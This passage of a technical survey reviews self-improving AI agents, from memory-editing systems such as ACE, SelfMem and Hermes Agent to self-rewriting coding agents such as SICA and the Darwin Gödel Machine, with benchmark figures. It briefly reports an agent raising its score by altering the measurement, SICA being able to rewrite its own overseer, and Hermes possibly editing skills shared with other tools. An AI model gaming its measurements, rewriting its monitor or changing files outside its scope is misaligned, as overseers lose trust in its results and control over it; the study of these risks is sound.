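ACE makes small edits to its memory to avoid a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse, which they saw in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet. In the version they tested, the model rewrites its whole memory after every task. On AppWorld, the memory had grown to 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) by step 60, and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model shortened the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory.

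Full rewrites are risky because the model loses any text it doesn't write out again. To keep 18,282 tokens, it has to reproduce all of them, and models tend to summarise instead. With itemized edits, an entry stays unless something removes it, so one careless step can add a bad entry but can't wipe out the others.

The collapse is a single case, but a broader comparison also supports itemized edits. ACE beat the ReAct agent by 17.0 points on AppWorld's normal test set when it used itemized edits, but by only 3.6 points without them. The playbook makes prompts longer, and the agent processed about twice as many tokens per test task as it did with GEPA's prompt. Most of the extra text is identical from call to call, so processing it takes little compute.

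### SelfMem and the rules for remembering

ACE's developers decided when it writes entries, what they look like and how they enter the prompt. SelfMem, which answers questions about long conversations, leaves more of these decisions to its agent. It keeps the complete transcript in a database that the agent can read but not change. The agent has tools to search the transcript, to add, merge, replace and delete notes, and to check notes for outdated or unsupported claims. It can also make up questions to test whether its notes would help. When a real question arrives, the prompt contains the notes and passages from the transcript, and the model is told to trust the passages if they conflict with the notes.

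A second loop revises the agent's strategy, a short text on what to store, when to merge and what to leave in the transcript. The agent processes some training conversations with the current strategy. A model then receives the overall score, the cost and statistics on the agent's tool use, but no individual questions or answers, and writes a new strategy for the next round.

Yang and colleagues tested SelfMem with GPT-5.4-nano on BEAM, a benchmark of questions about conversations of up to a million tokens, scored from 0 to 1. At 100,000 tokens, SelfMem scored 0.504, while the best alternative, a plain search that puts the five most similar turns into the prompt, scored 0.339. At a million tokens, they scored 0.454 and 0.320. At that length, SelfMem cost $2.00, slightly more than the search, and the commercial memory system Mem0 cost $18.83 and scored 0.292.

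Revising the strategy helped much less, raising the score on eleven held-out conversations from 0.472 with the original strategy to 0.497 with the final one. An intermediate strategy had the highest score, 0.510, but it was identified as the best using those same held-out scores, so luck probably inflated the number. The conversations contain about 220 questions, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03. SelfMem provides good evidence for letting an agent organise its own notes, but weak evidence that an agent can improve its own rules for taking them.

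The strategy the search found is to replace or merge notes in preference to adding new ones, and to keep only one or two. This is fairly safe in SelfMem, despite the apparent risk of context collapse, because the agent can check the transcript for anything missing from the notes.

### When accumulated memory does harm

Few agents have such a backup, and several studies from 2026 found that agents can do worse with memory than without it. The most thorough, *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), used puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, which show a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that turns one grid into the other. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 of these puzzles without any memory. It then went through the same puzzles again, receiving the correct solution to each and revising its stored lessons every time. After ten rounds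 it solved only 53% of them. When it wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle.

The fall from 100% to 53% overstates the damage, because the test included only the 19 puzzles the model had already solved, sometimes perhaps by luck. In a more informative repeat with 33 puzzles and ten full runs, average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. The 20-point loss is still remarkable because the agent had seen the solutions to these puzzles.

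Stronger models with more freedom had the same problem. Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave a coding agent full control over its memory, including the ability to delete anything, and measured its accuracy on puzzles as it learned.

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

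Since the highest score is partly luck, it is fairer to compare each model's final score with its score without memory. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished 10 points lower, GLM 5.2 finished level, and Claude Sonnet 5 still finished 8 points higher.

Accuracy seems to fall because the content of the notes gets worse. The model merges lessons from puzzles that have little in common, or leaves out the conditions under which a lesson holds. The amount of text doesn't seem to be the cause, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 points. In a shopping simulation, one stored routine led the agent to click "Next" over and over instead of buying the product, and deleting that routine raised its success rate.

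Two studies, one by Zhang, Lin and colleagues and the other by Song and colleagues, each compared ways of updating a memory from the same kind of experience. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| What the model may do to its notes | Puzzles, GPT-5.4 | WebArena, GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 | 54.6 |
| Only add notes | 50.0 | 70.1 |
| Add and delete whole notes | 64.0 | 72.9 |
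| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 | – |
| Keep full records and write no lessons | 76.6 | – |
| No memory | – | 64.2 |

The first three rows rank in the same order in both experiments, which supports making small edits, as ACE does, rather than rewriting. On WebArena, an agent that could rewrite its notes scored almost 10 points lower than one with no notes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe rewriting as the most damaging step, but their results suggest that showing the model its old notes while it writes new ones does at least as much harm. Forbidding rewrites gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the old notes during writing gained another 20. Errors in old notes apparently carry over into new ones even when the old notes are left unchanged.

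Adding notes without ever deleting any can also hurt an agent's performance, though the harm takes longer to appear. Song and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a sequence of programming tasks with three memory systems. Two earlier systems, AWM and ReasoningBank, helped at first but later did worse than no memory. After 400 tasks, they had accumulated 270 and 665 notes. The third system, Hippo, deletes a note when a better one replaces it, and had only 83. It solved 82% of a fixed set of unseen tasks, 16 percentage points more than a version that could only add notes. When there are hundreds of notes, useless ones take up prompt space that useful ones need, and a wrong note can be reused repeatedly.

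Whether agents should write lessons or just keep raw records of past attempts depends on the setting. On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, 79% with ACE and 90% with raw records. On AppWorld, where ACE had done well before, Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that ACE helped only one of four models when it had no access to correct answers. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) found that structured notes helped more than raw records in a benchmark where the agent's tools change over time, with scores of 30.2% without memory, 33.0% with raw records and 38.6% with structured notes. Old records may be less useful there because they show calls to tools that have since changed.

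Memory also takes up tokens that an agent could use to work longer. In *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026) gave a plain web agent the same total budget as agents with AWM, ReasoningBank or a third system, ASI. Across four WebArena sites and three models, the plain agent matched or beat all three overall. Song and colleagues argue for a similar control, in which the plain agent tries each task again. On four WebArena sites, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory solved 64.3% of tasks per attempt and 73.6% at least once in eight attempts. The second figure overstates the plain agent's performance, because a user would still have to know which attempt was correct. Hippo averaged 72.9% per attempt, but it makes eight attempts at each task it learns from.

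Memory seems to help most when the same kind of failure recurs. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a separate agent wrote skills based on failures in 16 training tasks, and a screening test on 12 other tasks determined which sets of skills to keep. The retained skills raised the success rate on 86 held-out tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. The gain disappeared where the held-out tasks no longer contained the failures that the skills addressed.

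### A deployed agent that edits its own files

Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* is a coding and general-purpose assistant that people run on their own machines and can reach through messaging apps. It writes its memory as short notes and skills.

The agent keeps its notes in two text files. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, MEMORY.md holds what the agent has learned about its surroundings and is limited to 2,200 characters, while USER.md describes the user's preferences and is limited to 1,375. The agent can add, change or remove entries in both. The scaffold copies the files into the system prompt only at the start of a session, so an edit doesn't appear there until the next session. Because the limits are tight, the agent soon has to delete or shorten old notes to make room for new ones.

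A skill is a folder with an instruction file, SKILL.md, and sometimes scripts that the agent can run. Nous Research's *work with skills* explains that Hermes can create and update skills itself and may offer to save its approach after solving a hard problem. Hermes can use a skill once its folder is in the right place, without any registration.

Since all of this is ordinary text on the user's machine, the user can read, correct or delete it. Hermes also has a component, the Curator, that tracks the skills the agent has written, uses a language model to review them and archives old ones.

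Users can also point Hermes to a skill folder that several AI tools share. Nous Research warns that Hermes may change or delete the shared skills if it has permission to write to the folder. Users who want to prevent this have to set file permissions or restrict the agent's tools. Otherwise, an edit that Hermes makes to improve itself can also change how the other tools behave.

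## Coding agents that rewrite their own source code

A coding agent can change its own scaffold code as well as its prompts and notes, because this code is a repository like the ones it repairs for its users. If a SWE-bench-style task gives the agent a copy of its own code and describes one of its weaknesses, the agent can use the same skills to write a new version of itself.

An agent that gets better at programming should also get better at reprogramming itself, which gives researchers a reason to hope that gains will build on each other. In He's experiments, by contrast, a better arithmetic prompt did not improve the editor. An earlier system, Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), uses a fixed agent to design other agents, so improvements in those agents do not improve the designer.

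### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025) gave both roles to a single agent, SICA. It started with tools for opening and overwriting files, running shell commands and doing arithmetic, and it could hand parts of a job to sub-agents. A separate language-model process, the overseer, checked SICA's progress every 30 seconds and could warn or stop it if it was stuck. SICA could rewrite the code for all of this, including the overseer.

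In each round, the outer loop picks the best version so far and tells it to look through the archive of earlier versions and their results, choose one improvement and build it. The new version then goes through the benchmarks. The measure of "best" includes cost and speed:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

Both fractions are capped at 1, and a task that reaches the five-minute limit earns half of U. An agent that solves a task in 120 seconds for $2 gets 0.85, and one that fails in the same time and at the same cost gets 0.35.

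Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the success rate rose from 17% to 53% in round 14 and was 51% in round 15. It fluctuated along the way, reaching 47% in round 9 but only 27% in round 13. A score on 50 tasks has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so luck explains some of this variation but not a rise of 36 points. Bad versions did little harm because the next round started from the best version so far.

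The low starting score explains part of the rise. The first version had five minutes per task and could change a file only by rewriting the whole file, which is slow. Robeyns and colleagues say much of the early improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. SICA wrote itself tools that change only part of a file. In round 9, it added a tool that parses Python code to find where a function or variable is defined.

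SICA hardly improved on mathematics and science questions. Its sub-agent for reasoning ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored 87% and 79% on the two benchmarks on its own. The whole agent started with an average of 76%. In many runs, the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini, so a better scaffold could add little.

SICA also had trouble finding good ideas. Its first few ideas strongly influenced the later ones, and a run that began with a poor idea, such as caching open files, tended to produce variations on it.

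### One iteration of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, the DGM, that sometimes goes back to weaker versions of itself and develops those, which can keep the search from getting stuck on one idea. The DGM is partly named after the theoretical program in *Goedel Machines*, which rewrites itself only if it can first prove that the change is useful. The DGM relies on tests instead of proofs.

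Its deliberately basic starting agent runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a command shell and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. Each iteration makes one new agent in five steps.

The first step is to choose a parent. Any agent in the archive can be chosen unless it has a perfect score, and its chance is proportional to the weight

w = σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

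Here s is the share of tasks the agent has solved, and c is the number of its children that can still edit code. The weight is always above zero. An agent that solves 40% of its tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.27. An agent that solves 50% and has four such children gets 0.50/5 = 0.10, so the outer loop is almost three times as likely to pick the weaker agent.

The outer loop then uses o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, to diagnose the parent. o1 receives the parent's source code and, for one task that the parent failed, the log, the parent's patch, the hidden tests and their results. It picks one improvement that should help on any repository and describes it as a GitHub issue, the usual way to request a change to a software project. Because the diagnosis comes from another model, only the next step is self-modification in the strict sense. Jenny Zhang and colleagues chose o1 because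 it reasoned better than the other models of the time, and they see no fundamental obstacle to having the agent diagnose itself.

Showing o1 the hidden tests could leak answers into the new agent's code. The developers read the logs and edits and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment on hallucination, however, one agent raised its score by altering the measurement.

The parent then receives the issue and a copy of its own repository, and it writes the code. It is the same program that solves benchmark tasks, started with an option that makes it work on itself. The edited copy becomes a child, and the parent stays in the archive unchanged. One such edit made the agent check whether its patch was empty or changed only test files and, if so, reset the project and try again, for up to three attempts. The parent also wrote tests for this check.

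Testing happens in stages to save money, because running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. The child first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 tasks and is one of the two best agents in the archive, it attempts another 140.

Finally, the child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score. In the SWE-bench experiment, only 51% of new agents passed this test, so almost half of the edits broke the agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, counts an agent as self-evolving only if its changes improve its later performance, which would exclude these failures. But they are still self-modifications, and the DGM can continue despite them because its outer loop keeps every working version and the agents can't edit that loop. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out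 that the procedure that turns a failure into an instruction is also fixed and handwritten.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine achieved

After 80 iterations, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%, measured on subsets of up to 200 tasks. OpenHands, an agent designed by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and 153 of them are from the web framework Django.

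On Polyglot, the parent still used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write its edits, but the agents used o3-mini to attempt the test tasks. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on all 225. If the best agent again solved 38% of the 50 search tasks, it solved about 29% of the other 175, twice the starting agent's rate.

Six edits lead from the starting agent to the best one on SWE-bench:

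1. Check each patch, and try again if it is empty or changes only test files.
2. View a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file.
3. Replace one passage of a file, and refuse if the passage is missing or occurs more than once.
4. Summarise older messages when the conversation gets too long for the model.
5. Write up to three patches, run the project's tests on each, and let a model choose among them.
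6. Show each new attempt the earlier patches with their test results, and ask the model to choose only if the best test scores are tied.

Edits 2 and 3 improve the crude editor the agent started with. Edits 5 and 6 add attempts at each task, so part of the gain comes from spending more per task. The developers confirm that the better agents cost more to run.

The first edit would also miss some test files. It recognises them mainly by whether their paths begin with `tests/` or `test_`, so it would treat `astropy/table/tests/test_table.py` as ordinary source code. The first 60 tasks come from Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level folder, so most of the tasks used to choose which agents to develop could not have exposed the mistake.

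Jenny Zhang and colleagues ran versions of the method with one part changed to find out which parts matter. The table shows the percentage of tasks the best agent solved.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| The starting agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
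| No archive, the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The third row tests whether gains build on each other. When the starting agent wrote every edit, so that no improvement could help with the next one, the score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Better editors can therefore account for at most 11 points on SWE-bench, and even that figure is uncertain because it comes from single runs. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference on that benchmark looks real, but the developers do not report repeats of the altered versions. Other researchers have since re-analysed the DGM's logs to find where its gains came from.

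The archive appears to matter more. Without it, the search made almost no progress, because one bad edit becomes the basis for all later ones. In the full run, the best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent so far would have abandoned both.

The improvements also carried over to other models, though unevenly. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0% of the 200 SWE-bench tasks and the best agent 59.5%. With o3-mini, the figures were 23.0% and 33.0%. But the agent that evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained almost nothing from its new code when it ran on Claude. Its score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about three of the 225 tasks each time. These small gains suggest that most of the Polyglot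 edits made up for weaknesses of o3-mini, although the developers count the results as evidence of generality.

The best evidence that the DGM found generally useful code comes from testing agents on a benchmark they had not evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%.

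All of these SWE-bench scores are low by today's standards. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), a February study of the leaderboard, lists an entry at 76.4%. Later that year, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) started with an agent that solved 68.3% of the DGM's first 60 tasks before making any changes. The agent ran on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model. New models have therefore raised scores at least as much as the DGM did by rewriting the scaffold.

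### Judging parents by their descendants

The DGM is more likely to select high-scoring agents as parents, on the assumption that a good programmer is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was 0.28 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot in runs of the DGM, and 0.44 and 0.27 in runs of SICA. High-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants, and some mediocre agents had strong ones.

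The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) therefore judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It adds up all the tests that members of the clade have taken and computes the share they passed:

clade score = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose agent A passed 6 of 10 tests and its two children passed 3 of 10 each. Agent B passed 4 of 10, but its children passed 6 and 8. A's clade score is 12/30, or 40%, and B's is 18/30, or 60%. The DGM's formula would make A the more likely parent by almost three to one, while B ranks higher under the HGM. A clade also has more test results than a single agent, so its score is less noisy. The HGM's estimates had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best score among an agent's descendants, after Wang and colleagues excluded the test results that would have revealed the answer.

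The HGM draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its clade score, then picks the agent with the highest number. The distribution is wide when there have been few tests, so an agent with little evidence against it can be picked even if its clade score isn't the highest.

The HGM also separates testing from editing. The DGM tests every new agent on at least 10 tasks, even if the agent fails the first nine. The HGM runs one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that looks bad. It creates a new agent whenever N^0.6 is at least the number of agents, where N is the number of tests so far. After 800 tests, this rule allows about 55 agents.

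Wang and colleagues compared the three systems from the same starting agent, with 800 tests each and subsets of about 60 tasks.

| System | SWE-bench score | CPU-hours | Polyglot score | CPU-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 40.0 | – | 20.3 | – |
| SICA | 50.0 | did not finish | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3 | 1,231 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7 | 517 | 30.5 | 347 |

The HGM solved only two more tasks than the DGM on each benchmark, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its saving in computer time is much larger, but some of that comes from running edits and tests in parallel, which the other systems could also do. SICA kept exceeding the model's input length limit and completed less than half of its SWE-bench run.

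In these experiments, the model that wrote the edits was stronger than the one that did the tasks. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 edited an agent that ran on GPT-5 mini, and on Polyglot, a large Qwen model edited an agent that ran on a small one. The editor and the edited agent shared the scaffold Σ but had different weights θ, so this is not quite self-modification if the agent includes its model.

A longer run, which used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, raised the score of an agent with GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tried the agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent, so the gain was about 5 points on new tasks, down from about 8 in the search. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer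 than the improved agent.

### Learning from several traces at once

In the DGM and the HGM, each edit responds to a single failed attempt. The editor has to guess whether the failure reveals a general weakness or was an accident of that task. The Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) uses the HGM's method for choosing parents and changes the evidence that the editor sees. Liu and colleagues borrow names from genetics for its three kinds of edit:

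- clonal mutation, where the editor sees one failed attempt, as before;
- reaction-norm mutation, where it sees the same agent's attempts at two different tasks and looks for a common weakness;
- cross-lineage hybridization, where it sees two agents' attempts at the same task, which at least one of them failed.

If all three are possible, the MGM picks the first with 10% probability and each of the others with 45%. They use logs already in the archive, so they require no extra tests.

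Liu and colleagues use a simple model to explain why comparing attempts might help. Suppose an agent has L = 100 features, each either right or wrong, and a task needs k = 5 of them to be right. If the agent fails because one of the five is wrong, the editor has a 20% chance of identifying it by guessing at random. If the same feature also makes the agent fail a second task, the editor can guess among only the features that both tasks need. There are on average 1 + (k − 1)²/(L − 1) = 1.16 of these, so the guess is correct at least 86% of the time. The calculation assumes that both failures have the same cause, which a real editor can't know. If the causes differ, the comparison may mislead the editor.

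Hybridization can move an idea from one line of descent to another. In one run, two early agents failed a JavaScript exercise about queens on a chessboard. A descendant of one solved it after learning to match the function names, values and error messages in the tests exactly. Its descendant, agent 8, kept this habit. Later, an agent from a separate line, which had not found the idea, read agent 8's log and rewrote its own code to do the same. Its child solved the exercise too. No code passed between the two lines, because the failing agent has to work out from the log what to change in itself.

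With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 200 tests, the MGM raised the score on 60 SWE-bench tasks from 68.3% to 78.3%, compared with 73.3% for the HGM, a difference of three tasks. An appendix to the same paper gives the MGM's result as 61.7%, lower than the starting score, and does not explain the discrepancy.

The results on Polyglot are much stronger. The agent's score on a subset of about 60 tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, compared with 77.9% for the HGM. On the full benchmark, the agent solved 210 of 225 tasks, or 93.3%. About three quarters of the 225 tasks weren't used in the search, so the gain can't come from fitting the agent to particular tasks.

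It is less clear how much the new kinds of edit contributed. The MGM reached 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The second score is lower than the 77.9% reached by the HGM, which has neither kind of edit. Either reaction-norm mutation lowers the score when used without hybridization, or results vary by several points from run to run. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited the number of repeats.

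The agent that evolved on Polyglot also did better than the starting agent on 60 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. It scored 26.7%, up from 16.7%, on SWE-bench Pro, which has harder problems in larger projects, and 55.0%, up from 41.7%, on SWE-bench Multilingual. HGM's agent scored 13.3% and 43.3%, about the same as the starting agent.

When Liu and colleagues replaced the model with Qwen3-Coder-Next, which is larger and specialised in programming but weaker at general reasoning, the MGM raised the SWE-bench score only from 33.3% to 41.7%. They conclude that self-improvement depends on an editor's ability to work out why an agent failed as well as its ability to write code. That fits the DGM's use of a reasoning model for diagnosis, although comparing two models can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of their other differences.

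### Small edits and regression tests

The DGM and its successors can rewrite any part of the agent's code, and many of their edits break it. *Self-Harness* (Hangfan Zhang, Shao Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent edit only a single file, which defines its instructions, tools, sub-agents and a few control rules. The same model does the tasks and writes the edits, using the current scaffold for both. Each round has three stages.

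The first is to look for patterns in the failures. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the evaluation system gives each failure three labels: why the result failed the test, what part the agent's behaviour played, and what general habit was behind it. Failures with the same three labels form a group. Two runs that timed out can be in different groups if one agent was stuck in a loop and the other was waiting for a download.

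In the second stage, the model reads about the largest and most fixable groups and proposes several different edits. Each edit must address one habit and change only what that requires. The model also sees which behaviour already works and should be kept, and which edits it has tried before.

The third stage is regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken anything that worked before. The outer loop runs each edited agent on the original tasks and on a second set that the model never sees. It accepts the edit if the agent passes more tasks than before in at least one set and no fewer in the other. If several edits qualify, it merges them.

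MiniMax M2.5, for example, often spent so long exploring that it never wrote the file a task asked for. Its accepted edits added an instruction to create a first version of the output early, and a reminder that interrupts it after 50 tool messages to stop it repeating itself. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B tended to repeat failed commands, and in one task it deleted the script it was supposed to deliver. Under its new scaffold, it must not repeat an identical command and must create a file as soon as an error shows that the file is missing. GLM-5 received instructions to keep newly installed tools available in later shell sessions.

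The table shows success rates on the tasks whose logs the model never saw, before and after the edits.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 40.5 → 61.9 | 34.8 → 40.9 | 45.6 → 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 23.8 → 38.1 | 18.2 → 39.4 | 20.0 → 44.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.9 → 57.1 | 48.5 → 50.0 | 41.1 → 77.8 |

Hangfan Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but the outer loop used them to decide which edits to accept, so they are validation tasks as this report uses the term. The acceptance rule also passes some useless edits by chance. If an edit has no effect, each of the two differences will be zero or better slightly more than half of the time, so roughly three in ten such edits will pass. The rule also almost guarantees that the final scores will look better than the first ones.

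How much this matters depends on the size of the gain. The rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is 9 more successes in 42 attempts, and some of them may be luck. GLM-5's gain on SWE-bench is one more success. But luck can't explain its 37-point rise in 180 attempts on AppWorld, and Qwen3.5 improved by at least 14 points on all three benchmarks.

### Comparisons with human-designed scaffolds

All of these systems started from simple agents, so a large gain doesn't necessarily mean that the result is better than what people would have built. The DGM and the HGM performed about as well as the best human-designed agents that their developers tested on the same model. Hangfan Zhang and colleagues compared their agents only with the minimal ones they started from.

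*One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) extended the comparison to eight programming languages and three models. After automatic editing, a minimal scaffold matched or beat the human-designed mini-SWE-agent in 14 of the 24 combinations of language and model. Editing worked best with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the edited scaffolds for that model beat mini-SWE-agent in every language except Python. In Python, the language of SWE-bench Verified, editing brought almost no gain with any model, and GPT-5-mini gained little in any language.

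Agents do worse when they have to build a scaffold from scratch. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026) asked coding agents to build a new agent for a given model and set of tasks. Only 5 of 39 combinations of model and tools beat the average of the human-designed scaffolds, and four of the five used proprietary frontier models. On SWE-bench, where the new agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, none fully surpassed the human baseline.

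## Programs that improve the procedure by which they improve

An agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Wang and colleagues found only a loose link between the two abilities even in programming, where both call for similar skills. For other kinds of work there may be no link. *Hyperagents* gives the example of poetry, where an agent could become a much better writer without getting better at rewriting its own code.

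Some researchers have therefore tried to improve the editor directly. Their results are easiest to judge against a system that never changes its editor.

### A fixed editor that designs other agents

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), had GPT-4 design agents that ran on the weaker GPT-3.5. They gave GPT-4 a framework of fewer than 100 lines for calling a model and formatting prompts, so a new agent is a single Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. Each round has four steps:

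1. GPT-4 reads an archive of agents, which at first holds only human designs. It describes an idea for a new agent and writes the code.
2. It reviews the design twice to make sure that it is new.
3. The outer loop tests the agent on validation tasks. If the code crashes, GPT-4 gets up to five chances to fix it.
4. The agent joins the archive with its score.

After 30 rounds, the best agents beat all the human designs that Hu and colleagues tested. On mathematics problems in several languages, the best agent solved 53.4% and the best human design solved 39.0%. On reading comprehension, they scored 79.4 and 65.8. The gains on general knowledge and graduate-level science were only 3 to 4 points, about the size of the margin of error. Some designs also worked on new tasks. An agent found in the mathematics search scored 69.5% on GSM8K, a different set of mathematics problems, where the best human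 design scored 43.6%.

Later designs often built on earlier ones. In a search on ARC puzzles, the best agent criticised its answers using a method that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. But the designer in the last round was the same GPT-4 with the same instructions as in the first. Only the growing archive of designs could have made it a better designer, and the archive may have hindered it.

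El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, varied which earlier agents the editor was shown. With the full archive, as in ADAS, the chosen agents averaged 52.2 on held-out questions from four benchmarks. They averaged 55.9 when the editor was shown only the seven original human designs, and 55.2 when it was shown the seven best agents so far. Most of the gap came from one benchmark, and each figure averages only three runs, but there is no sign that the full archive helped the editor. With the cost of the search included, the new agents became cheaper per correct answer than the human designs only after about 15,000 questions on two of the benchmarks, and never did on the other two.

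Hu and colleagues pointed out that the editor is an agent too, so the same method could improve it. They left this for future work, although another group had tried something similar a year earlier.

### The Self-Taught Optimizer

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, treat the editor as one more program to improve. They call it an improver, I, and define it by its inputs and output:

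s′ = I(u, s, L), ideally with u(s′) much higher than u(s).

Here s is the current solution to a problem, and in the experiments this solution is always source code. The utility u consists of a function that scores solutions and a description of that function for the model to read. L is the frozen language model. A task consists of a utility and a starting solution.

The seed improver, I₀, is a short human-written program. It gives the model the solution and the description of the utility, prompts it for several better versions, scores them with u and returns the best.

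Zelikman and colleagues score an improver by how good its results are. Its meta-utility û is the average utility of the solutions it produces on a set D of ordinary problems, which they call downstream tasks:

û(I) = (1/|D|) × the sum of u(I(u, s, L)) over all tasks (u, s) in D.

If an improver starts with two programs that score 0.3 and 0.5 and turns them into programs that score 0.6 and 0.8, its meta-utility is 0.7.

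An improver is itself source code, and û is a function that scores such code. So û and I together are also a task, and the improver can work on it:

I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

In the first round of STOP, the seed improver receives its own code as the solution to improve. It prompts the model for several new improvers, runs each on the downstream tasks, and returns the best one as I₁. In the second round, I₁ does the same with its own code. This is self-modification in the strict sense, because each improver edits its own code. STOP can therefore change the code that runs the search, which is fixed in Promptbreeder.

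STOP needs many model calls because of this nesting. To test one candidate improver, the program has to run it on every downstream task, and each run makes its own calls to the model. One round took about 3,000 calls to GPT-4.

### A definition that avoids circularity

Meta-utility measures how well an improver improves ordinary programs, but STOP uses the improver to improve improvers. Zelikman and colleagues treat the first skill as a proxy for the second. A direct definition of the second skill tends to be circular, because a good improver of improvers produces good improvers, and those are good partly because of the improvers they would produce in turn.

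An appendix shows a way out. It uses a slightly simpler kind of program, a maximizer M, which takes a utility and returns a solution without needing one to start from. Imagine a coin that lands heads with probability λ. On heads, M's score is its average utility on the downstream tasks, ũ(M). On tails, M first has to produce a new maximizer, and another coin toss decides how to score that one:

u^λ(M) = ũ(M) with probability λ, or u^λ(M(u^λ)) with probability 1 − λ.

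The coin eventually lands heads, so the definition always gives an answer. If λ is 1/2, M's own performance gets half of the weight, the performance of the maximizer it produces gets a quarter, that of the next one gets an eighth, and so on. The experiments use the simpler û.

An improver might also do well on the tasks in D and badly on others. Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the meta-utility of every improver up to l characters long is within ε of its expected utility on new tasks of the same kind, where

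ε = √((l ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n),

k is the number of different characters and n is the number of tasks in D. The guarantee is far too weak to help in practice. For programs of 1,000 characters from an alphabet of 100, an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 460,000 tasks. The main experiment used five, all copies of the same one, so the evidence that its improvers are general has to come from trying them on other problems.

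### Noisy parity and five new tasks

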